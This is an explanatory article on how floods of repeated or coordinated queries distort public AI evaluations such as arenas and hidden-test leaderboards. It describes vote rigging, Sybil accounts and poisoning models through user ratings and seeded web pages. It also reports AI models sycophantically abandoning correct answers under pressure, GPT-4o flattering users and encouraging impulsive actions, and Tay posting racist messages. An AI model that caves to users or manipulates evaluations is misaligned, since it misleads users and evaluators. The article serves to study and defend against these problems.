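# Robustness of public AI evaluations to floods of repeated or coordinated queries

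## What is a public evaluation, and what does it mean to flood one?

A public evaluation is a test of AI systems in which people outside the organiser's control can ask questions, vote on answers or submit their own systems. Most public evaluations today test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that consumers, investors and technology companies treat the best-known rankings as credible signals of quality. Developers therefore have a reason to try to improve their place.

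Flooding an evaluation means sending so many questions, votes or submissions that the result depends on their number rather than their content. Some floods are accidental, but in a coordinated campaign, many accounts or people deliberately follow a shared plan to move a result in one direction.

### Forms of public evaluation

The simplest form of public evaluation is open questioning of a chatbot already in service. Suppose a newspaper invites readers to ask a company's chatbot how to vote by post and to send in the answers. Two thousand readers do so, and the newspaper prints the share of answers containing a mistake. The newspaper doesn't control who asks, how often or in what words, and the company may update the chatbot during the evaluation.

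In an arena, users vote by comparing answers from two unnamed models and choosing the better one. The leading example is the website Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes its main mode. A visitor might ask for a toast for a sister's wedding. The site shows answers from two models it has picked, side by side and labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

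The third form is a leaderboard with a hidden test set, meaning questions whose answers the organiser withholds. An organiser might write 1,000 chemistry problems and invite teams to submit systems. Each team learns only its overall score, say 71% correct, and the leaderboard ranks teams by that score. A flood here consists of submissions rather than votes. A team that enters eighty slightly different versions of its system receives eighty scores, and it can use the earlier scores to design each new version, which is called adaptive querying.

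### How votes become a score

A hidden test set yields a percentage directly. An arena has only a long record of wins and losses between pairs of models, and many pairs have met only a few times. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such a record into one score per competitor. If model A has score a and model B has score b, the probability that A wins a vote is

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

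Only the difference between the scores matters. The organiser fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023) by LMSYS, the research organisation that first ran the platform.

Leaderboards usually show these scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The curve is the same, but the formula uses powers of ten and divides the difference by 400:

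P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400)).

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.562. The probability is 1/(1 + 0.562), so A should win about 64% of the votes. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%.

The formula also converts votes to points, so it can show how a flood of votes changes a lead. Suppose an arena has just two models, A and B, and 1,000 votes (the minimum Arena collects before it lists a model). If A has won 640 and B 360, A leads by 100 points. Another 100 votes, all for B, would make the tally 640 to 460 and cut the lead to about 57 points. In a real arena, A also meets dozens of other models, and those battles dampen the effect.

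However, the gaps at the top of a real leaderboard are small. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the first-ranked model on Arena won 58% of its votes against the twentieth. That is a difference of about 56 rating points, or roughly three per place, and a model with a three-point lead should win only 50.4% of the time.

LMSYS adopted the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023. It had started with the classic Elo system, which updates both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. Those ratings varied too much, so LMSYS began shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and computing Elo scores from each. The Bradley–Terry method computes scores from all the votes at once, so their order makes no difference. A burst of votes just before publication therefore affects the scores no more than the same votes spread over months. But the method assumes that each AI model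 stays the same throughout, which an arena's operator cannot guarantee for a model that runs on a developer's own servers.

### What a flood can change

A public score can shift for several reasons that are hard to tell apart. In 2023, for example, LMSYS rated the March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152. LMSYS offered three possible explanations: users preferred the older version, the mix of users and questions had shifted over the summer, or the comparison was unfair because the older version had never been compared with the newest models. LMSYS put the older version back online and gathered 1,000 new votes, and it still did well. This case did not involve a flood, but a flood can work through similar channels, and it helps to keep four targets separate.

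One target of a flood is the model's answers. If a chatbot starts every conversation afresh, earlier queries don't affect its answers. They can if the system remembers past exchanges or the developer later trains it on them. Such training is a normal use of the data. According to Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company passes conversations to developers who test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models.

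A flood can also change the sample, meaning the questions and answers that the organiser counts, without changing the model. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, compared GPT-4 with Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat on different topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. These figures are rough, since each topic had 30 prompts and the judge was another version of GPT-4, but they show how much the mix of topics can affect the result. If half the questions are about games and half about films, GPT-4 wins 75% overall. If a crowd submits enough film questions to make up 90% of the total, GPT-4's share drops to about 58%, even though neither model has changed and every judgement is sincere.

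The score is the most direct target in an arena, because anyone who votes against their real opinion adds a false result to the calculation. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that voters can also raise a model's rank with false votes in battles between two other models, since its rank depends on the strength of its competitors.

Finally, a flood can make the service less available. Zhang (2025) notes in *LMArena*, a profile of the company for an investment research firm, that each question to an arena triggers paid requests to the companies that host the models. A flood can therefore run up bills, slow the site or force the organiser to close it temporarily, even if the organiser later discards every vote. A slow site can also bias the result, because the people who give up may differ from those who wait.

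A single flood can affect all four, and a remedy for one may not protect the others. For example, an organiser can protect the answers from change by testing a frozen snapshot (a fixed version of a model with fixed settings), but the votes and the choice of questions remain as exposed as before.

### Who is behind a flood

Floods can also be accidental. In early 2024 Chatbot Arena received between 1,000 and 2,000 votes a day, and Chiang and colleagues saw the number jump whenever the site added models or updated the leaderboard. These surges strain the service, and they may also skew the sample if the people who come for a launch ask different questions from regular users.

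A single persistent user is a different case. Chiang and colleagues manually identified 25 users whose inputs were highly repetitive or meaningless, such as one who typed "hi" 100 times. A bored person or a simple script could produce such inputs. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each, so a person who casts 100 votes has as much influence as nearly forty average users.

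A person who wants more influence without standing out can open more accounts. Accounts that one party controls but presents as separate people are called Sybil accounts. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder, and computer scientists have used it since the early 2000s. The damage these accounts can do depends largely on how easy they are to create, which takes very little effort on a site where visitors can vote without logging in.

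The hardest case to classify is many real people acting together. If 1,000 of a developer's admirers see a post asking for support and cast three votes each, the arena gains 3,000 votes, though no account might look more active than average. Each account belongs to a real person who may sincerely like the model. One can argue that these voters are part of the public whose opinion the arena is meant to measure. One can also argue that a ranking is useful to a stranger only if the voters resemble users in general, and that people recruited by a single post do not.

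### Why evaluations are open at all

An organiser could avoid most of this by writing the questions in private and paying a panel to judge the answers. The main objection is that fixed questions leak into training data, and a model can then score well because it has seen the answers. Fixed tests also tend to leave out questions without a single correct answer, which make up much of what people ask a chatbot.

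Open questioning supplies the variety and new prompts that such tests lack. Arena suggests no prompts, and visitors type whatever they like. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts by subject into 600 clusters, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest held only 1% of the total. The conversations covered more than 100 languages, although 77% were in English. As of December 2024, about three quarters of each day's prompts were new, according to Zhang.

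The public's votes also matched expert judgment fairly well. Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students check a sample of battles with the help of search engines. The crowd agreed with these experts in 72% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. However, the crowd may not be representative even though anyone could vote, because Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

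The features that attract honest users to Arena are equally useful to a campaign. Arena is free, anyone can join, and visitors choose their own questions. It hides the models' names to stop people from voting for a favourite, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a determined user could usually work out whether a particular model had written an answer. LMArena, as the company was then known, published its leaderboard code and samples of votes so that outsiders could check the rankings, but an attacker can use the same material to rehearse. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) rehearsed such an attack for research. It replayed about 1.7 million past votes offline and found that hundreds of new votes could raise a model's rank.

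The stakes have grown since then. In October 2026 investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, and the company reported tens of millions of visitors a month, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). There is much less evidence that manipulation campaigns have happened than that they are possible. In a note to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings at the time, though a successful campaign by real people might leave few signs.

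### What robustness means

No open evaluation can withstand an adversary with unlimited votes, so a useful definition of robustness has to set a limit. An evaluation is robust if its result changes little when an adversary with limited resources adds activity, and if honest users can still take part. The definition should give figures for both the adversary's resources, which may be votes, accounts, people or dollars, and the largest change that counts as "little".

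The two-model arena with its 640 to 360 tally illustrates the definition. Suppose the organiser tolerates a shift of up to 10 rating points in A's lead. Twenty-one extra votes for B stay within that tolerance and twenty-two exceed it, so the arena is robust to a budget of 21 votes. More honest votes make the arena more robust, and ten times as many in the same proportion would raise the budget to about 210.

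Hays and colleagues use a similar definition for a different threat, a developer who enters several copies of one model hoping that one gets lucky. They call a ranking method approximately clone-robust if a developer can gain only a little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once. Under their proposed method, the limit on this gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per pair of models, so quadrupling the votes halves the limit.

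A five-point shift in a model's score is trivial as a measure of quality, but it can change the ranking when neighbouring models are three points apart. In an extreme case, The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top-ranked model by removing just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes. However, they searched the whole record for the most influential votes to remove, which someone who can only add votes cannot do, and the two models that swapped places were both versions of GPT-4. On MT-bench, a test with 80 fixed questions and expert judges, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgements to change the leader. They attributed MT-bench's greater stability to that design, which also gives up the fresh questions that an arena is meant to collect.

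The condition about honest users rules out the easy solutions. An organiser who accepts votes only from a dozen colleagues has little to fear from Sybil accounts, but the evaluation is no longer public. A milder limit, such as a cap of 50 votes per person, would have cut short the user who typed "hi" 100 times, but it would also have restricted some enthusiasts. Chiang and colleagues compared their 25 suspicious users with 25 normal ones, each of whom had cast at least 50 votes.

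## How does asking the same thing many times change what an evaluation finds?

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so what people find depends partly on how often they ask. The Chatbot Arena user who typed "hi" 100 times, for example, probably saw many different greetings. Repeating a question gives a better estimate of how often a model fails on it. Repetition also makes people more likely to see a rare failure, and someone who publishes only the failures can make a reliable model look bad.

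### Why one question gets several answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. Suppose a chatbot's answer about postal voting begins "The deadline is", and the model gives the correct day, "Friday", a probability of 90% and "Monday" 10%. About one reader in ten will see the wrong day.

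A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Computers round the numbers they add, so a sum can depend very slightly on the order of the additions. Servers also process questions from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes this batching as a frequent cause of variation at temperature zero. When two tokens are nearly tied, the tiny difference can change which one ranks first, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). A flood changes how many questions arrive together, so in principle it can slightly alter other people's answers even if the model retains nothing between questions.

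Rounding matters little when the model strongly favours one token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several models and types of hardware and found that rounding had a significant effect for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and a negligible effect near 0 or 1. A change of model version can make a larger difference. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may silently replace a model with a new version under the same name. If that happens during a month of repeated questions, the results come from two models.

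*Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), an early audit, found that a chatbot's answers to the same question could differ in accuracy. In October 2023, four people each put the same 28 questions about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine to Perplexity, Google Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat, producing 336 answers. As precautions, they opened a new chat for each question, used the same university network and worked at about the same time. The researchers marked each answer for accuracy and found that the marks for two runs of the same chatbot differed on anywhere from 3% to 53% of the questions. In one run, Bard denied that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region, while in another it called this a realistic possibility. The researchers thought temperature was the most likely cause of the variation. Those chatbot versions are long out of date, so the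 percentages don't describe current ones, but the precautions are still sensible.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose a model gives a badly wrong answer to a certain question with probability p. A single try goes well with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all n of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n, and therefore

P(at least one failure in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

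For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries on average, the formula gives these results:

| Who asks | Tries | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 50 times | 50 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 200 people, 50 times each | 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 accounts, 50 times each | 50,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

The model is equally reliable in every row. In the middle row, 10,000 tries at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 yield one failure on average, but some groups of 10,000 tries contain two or three failures, and about 37% contain none.

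The formula also shows how little a short run of good answers proves. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n good answers. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models the same moral question 21 times. They noted that even when all 21 answers agreed, the model might still give the opposite answer up to 13% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 good answers with no failures. A large crowd can therefore help an honest organiser find problems that a small test would almost certainly miss.

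### Failures without a denominator

Now suppose the people behind the 1,000 accounts post genuine screenshots of their five bad answers online and don't mention the other 49,995. Without the total, a reader can't tell whether the model failed five times in 50 tries, which is 10%, or five times in 50,000, which is 0.01%.

This does the most harm when people compare models. Suppose model A fails once in 10,000 tries and model B once in 1,000. People campaigning against A ask it the question 50,000 times, while B's ordinary users ask it 500 times. A produces five failures on average, and B has a 61% chance of producing none. B fails ten times as often as A, but anyone who judges by the number of failure screenshots will probably prefer it.

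The same distortion can arise without any campaign. Suppose a newspaper invites 2,000 readers to ask a chatbot about postal voting, and 100 of them get a wrong answer. All 100 send it in because it is interesting. Only one in ten of the other 1,900 send in theirs, which adds 190 correct answers. The newspaper receives 290 answers and prints an error rate of 34%, when the real rate was 5%.

Publishing a failure on its own can be reasonable. One genuine example proves that the model can fail in that way, and if the failure is dangerous, its developer should want to know however rare it is. But the example doesn't show how often the model fails or whether a rival is safer.

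### What copies of a question are worth

Publishing every answer solves the denominator problem, but the total can still make the evidence look stronger than it is. If an organiser wants to know how often a model makes mistakes in general, 100 answers to one question are much less informative than one answer to each of 100 questions. A question that is hard for the model tends to produce mistakes every time, so repeating it adds little new information.

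Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise estimate. If there are n answers in all, with m answers to each question, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The correlation ρ measures how much more alike answers to the same question are than answers to different questions. If ρ = 0, repeating a question is as informative as asking a new one, but if ρ = 1, every repeat gives the same result as the first and only the number of distinct questions matters.

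If an evaluation collects 100 answers to each of 100 questions, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives an effective sample size of 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 198. If 10% of the answers are wrong, treating all 10,000 as independent gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 4.2 points.

With ten answers per question instead of 100, the organiser would have 1,000 answers and an effective sample size of 182. With a million answers per question, the effective sample size would still be just below 200. A crowd that keeps pasting the same 100 questions can therefore teach the organiser almost nothing more about the model in general, however many accounts it uses, while new questions would help much more.

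The value of ρ depends on the model and the questions, and it can be high. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied 81 factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had answered wrongly twice. Asking them again in a new chat corrected none of the errors. This overstates the correlation for questions in general, because Tran selected questions on which the model had already erred repeatedly. Two runs of Bing Chat in the 2023 audit disagreed on half the questions, which implies a much lower ρ. Because ρ varies this much, an organiser has to estimate it from the answers.

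None of this applies to someone who cares about only one question. If the goal is to estimate how often a chatbot gives the wrong voting deadline, 10,000 independent tries in new chats count as 10,000 observations.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

A developer can't always ask a model enough questions to see a rare failure directly. A typical test contains hundreds or thousands of questions, while a popular chatbot may receive billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use a small test to estimate what will happen over a much larger number of questions, which they describe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models.

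They start by measuring a failure probability for each question, even if the model passes on the first try. The chance that at least one of n different questions produces a failure is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which is the earlier formula with a separate probability for each question. This total can be high even when every individual probability is low. Jones and colleagues also found that repeated attempts raise the chance of getting past a model's refusals.

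Much of the risk often comes from a few unusually effective questions, which a small test may miss. Jones and colleagues found that the failure probability of the worst question in a sample rises in a regular way as the sample grows. Suppose the worst question in a typical sample of 100 causes a failure with probability 10^−4, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10^−2. The exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 questions should have a probability of 10^−1, or 10%, and the worst of 100,000 about 32%. In real data the exponent may shrink faster or more slowly. The researchers transform the probabilities so that the pattern becomes a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest values in the test, and extend it to larger samples.

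In their main example, they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000. Their estimates of misuse risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of sample sizes, their forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the values. This advantage is important because an underestimate is worse for a developer than an overestimate.

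These forecasts are more useful for a flood of ordinary questions than for a hostile one. Jones and colleagues assumed that later questions would resemble the test questions, and they acknowledged that real adversaries may adapt to the model's answers. People in a coordinated campaign who share their most effective questions break this assumption on purpose. The experiments also covered increases of at most a thousandfold, far less than the increase from a small test to billions of questions.

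### Objecting within one conversation

A user can also repeat a question by disputing the answer in the same conversation. The model then receives the whole exchange as input, including the objections, so the tries are no longer independent. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises an early experiment, FlipFlop, in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after being asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

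Newer models also change correct answers if the objections go on long enough. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a stubborn user who believes something false. The simulated user had to offer a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and it kept to this until turn 12, when it agreed with the user. Another model judged whether the answer had collapsed, meaning that it stated the false claim as a fact. The table shows the share of 100 questions on which the answer had collapsed by a given turn.

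| Model | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |

The figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model's first answer did not give the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers and may have favoured or penalised its own, although a human who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88. On a second set of questions, which contained stereotypes rather than factual errors, collapse by turn 25 ranged from 20% to 62%. Two organisers testing GPT-5.6 Terra on the same factual questions could report 25% or 65%, depending only on when they stopped.

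The content of the objections seems to matter more than their number. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta asked nine leading models for verdicts on texts, such as whether a post was toxic, and then challenged each verdict for ten turns. When the challenge was the same mild objection each time, the models kept about 80% of their verdicts, and that figure barely changed after the second turn. If each turn had carried an equal and independent risk of a changed verdict, 80% after two turns would have fallen to about 33% after ten. When another language model wrote a new challenge each turn in response to the conversation, the models kept only about 50%. The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases. On ordinary examples from one dataset, models changed their verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often than on borderline cases when the objection was repeated, but about as often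 when the challenges responded to the conversation.

A single objection can be enough to change a model's correct answer if it comes with an argument. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested this with 308 medical questions. After a model had answered correctly, they sent it a message in which a supposed doctor said the answer was wrong and supported an incorrect one with a plausible but invented explanation. This changed about 30% of the correct decisions.

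Some changes of answer are temporary, so the result also depends on whether an organiser counts a wrong answer at any point or only at the end. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine models on questions each had answered correctly, following each answer with eight different objections in random order. GPT-5.1 changed its answer at least once on 33 of 578 questions, or 6%. Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664, or 52%, but in about half of those cases it later returned to the right answer.

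These experiments mostly count losses, since the simulated user is wrong or the model's first answer is right. Real users sometimes object to real mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a formula for the net effect. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the model abandons after an objection, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is

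(1 − a)c − ak.

Objecting to every answer raises a model's score only if its initial accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of its wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of its right answers it abandons. If a model corrects 40% of its mistakes and abandons 10% of its right answers, the threshold is 80%. A model that starts at 90% gains four percentage points from corrections but loses nine from abandoned answers, so its score falls by five. A model that starts at 60% gains ten points under the same rates. Habitual objectors can therefore do more harm to the score of a model that is already more accurate.

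Two models can change their answers equally often after a user objects and still behave very differently. Huang and Zhang tested eleven leading models in about 760,000 short exchanges. They replayed each exchange with and without the objection, and subtracted the changes that happened without it. On arithmetic questions, an objection often led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work, and when the user stated the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

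The wording of an objection can change which model looks weakest. On moral questions, stating the opposite opinion made GPT-5 mini change its answer 38 percentage points more often, while a mild challenge with no stated opinion added only 5 points. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated. A campaign to embarrass a particular model can look for the wording that model is most sensitive to, then stop as soon as the answer changes.

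### How to report repeated questions

A sound report gives a rate, the number of tries and an uncertainty interval. For the campaign of 1,000 accounts, that would be "5 wrong answers in 50,000 separate chats, or 1.0 per 10,000 (95% interval 0.3 to 2.3)". This interval assumes independent tries at a single question. If a test has many questions with several answers each, the organiser should use a method that keeps related answers together. The usual choice is a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole groups of answers at random and records how much the result varies. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports its results this way, separately for single-turn and multi-turn tests. The intervals can be wide. For example, one model gave in to the user on 18.6% of the items in a set called ClockQA, with an interval from 6.7% to 35.4%.

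The log should contain every attempt, including refusals, broken answers and abandoned chats. Omitting these can distort the rate as much as omitting successes. Huang and Zhang excluded unreadable replies from their main figures, but where those replies were unevenly distributed, they checked whether their main results would keep the same direction if all the unreadable replies had gone to one side.

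Each try needs a new chat with memory turned off, or earlier answers will influence later ones. The organiser should also record the date and the exact model version, and use a frozen snapshot if the developer offers one.

Organisers should fix the number of tries and turns before the test begins. A participant who keeps asking until the model fails will always have a failure to report, whatever the model's true failure rate. If the test includes objections to the model's answers, organisers should report the wording of the objections and count wrong answers the model corrected separately from right answers it abandoned. They should also include a control in which they ask again without objecting. In the Meta experiments, changes that added no new information, such as repeating the question or reordering the arguments, altered 2% to 9% of the verdicts, depending on the model.

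These rules are hard to enforce when people use a company's own chatbot and choose what to send in. An organiser who provides a separate page for the questions can record every attempt automatically and cap the number per account, though a cap also restricts honest participants.

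## Can a coordinated crowd change what the model tells everyone else?

A crowd can change what a chatbot tells other people, but not by asking questions alone.

### Why questions alone leave a model unchanged

A language model's knowledge and habits are stored in its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. Answering questions doesn't change them. Suppose 1,000 accounts each tell a chatbot 50 times that the deadline for postal votes is Monday, when it is Friday. The chatbot may end up agreeing with some of them, but if nothing carries over between chats, the next person to ask has the same chance of getting the right answer as before.

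Crowd input can outlast a conversation by four main routes, which differ in speed and reach.

| Route | When it takes effect | Whose answers it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | In the next conversation | Usually one user's |
| Training on user feedback | At a later model update, often after weeks or months | Everyone who uses the updated model |
| Web pages the chatbot reads before answering | Once a search engine picks up the page, after hours or weeks | Anyone whose question brings up the page |
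| Later training data | When a new model comes out, often after many months | Everyone who uses the new model |

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft intended Tay to learn about language from the people who chatted with it, according to Fortune (2016). Pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, started offensive conversations with it, and within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

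Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who wrote the apology, said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He didn't explain the oversight, so it is unclear how much the crowd changed what Tay wrote to strangers and how much Tay was repeating what people had just written to it. Developers of today's chatbots usually collect data and release a retrained model later, which gives them a chance to test the new version.

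### Saved memory

Many chatbots can save notes about a user, such as a food allergy, and read them in later chats. These notes normally belong to one account, so if a campaigner asks a chatbot to remember that the voting deadline is Monday, the note can affect that campaigner's later chats but nobody else's.

Even so, private memory can distort an evaluation that collects answers from people's own accounts. A thousand campaigners could save the same false note to memory, open new chats and ask about the deadline in neutral words. Their screenshots would show the neutral question and the wrong answer, but not the note.

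What strangers tell a chatbot can affect a user's answers only if the chatbot keeps a shared memory. For example, if a company puts a chatbot in a group chat and lets it keep one set of notes for all the members, one member's false note could change the answer for the whole group.

### Training on user feedback

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI can use those ratings in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some users' ratings can therefore affect the answers everyone gets.

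OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that used such ratings and went wrong. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

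The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, training favours the honest answer by 0.72 to 0.66. If its weight falls to 60%, training favours the flattering answer by 0.72 to 0.64, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

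This was a side effect of ordinary feedback, and nobody has suggested that a campaign caused it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and also named changes to memory and fresher data as possible contributors, so the effect of the ratings alone is unknown.

OpenAI's tests also failed to stop the release. The model did well on the company's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Relying on an arena could lead to the same mistake, since its rankings also depend on what visitors prefer at the time.

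### Deliberately poisoned feedback

A few people might also use ratings to teach a model something false. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could do this as an ordinary user, who can ask questions and rate answers but can't write the model's answers. They worked mainly with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and mixed simulated attacker ratings with a public collection of ordinary feedback.

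In one experiment, researchers tried to make the model accept an invented animal called a "wag". Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were hostile. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The researchers attributed the high starting rate to small models' tendency to make things up when a financial question is ambiguous.

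Adding honest feedback did little to dilute the attack. When the researchers combined 100 hostile examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They explain that the hostile examples all push the weights in the same direction, while the ordinary ones mostly concern other subjects and so don't counteract this. By contrast, in the two-model arena described earlier, ten times as many honest votes made the result about ten times as hard to shift. Having many honest users may not protect a developer who trains on feedback to the same degree.

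The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as a chatbot normally does. For the invented animal and the financial news, the model went back to its original answers in tests with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were hostile. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception. With 200 hostile examples out of 2,000, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended tasks. The researchers suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact.

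The effect also depended on the training method. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate good and bad ratings. With another common method, which learns from pairs of answers, the researchers reported effects of only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. They couldn't test commercial chatbots, whose developers may filter feedback before using it. The experiments therefore show that ratings can change what a model tells other users, but not how many ratings a campaign would need to change ChatGPT.

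User feedback also changes the model too slowly to affect most short evaluations. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. Ratings submitted during a two-week evaluation would probably not change the public model until the evaluation had ended, but they could affect the next round of a test that runs every few months.

### The Pravda dispute

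Many chatbots search the web before answering and give the model the text of the pages they find. Anyone who can put text on those pages may be able to change the answer, even though the model's weights stay the same. The effect can end when the pages disappear or drop down the search results.

The Pravda network is a large group of websites linked to the Kremlin. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard argued that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with false stories, so that chatbots would find them in searches or learn them in training. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, gave a similar warning.

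Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower figures. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) referred to a Pravda site, and just four of these used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as one side of conflicting reports, which could make the sites look more credible than they are.

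The choice of questions explains part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues describe NewsGuard's questions as obscure and designed to get around safety filters. They used five of those questions, three about well-known false claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and five they wrote to match very specific Pravda stories, with names, figures or places that no reliable outlet had covered. The table shows which questions led to Pravda links.

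| Type of question | Answers | Answers that referred to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Three about widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five matching specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

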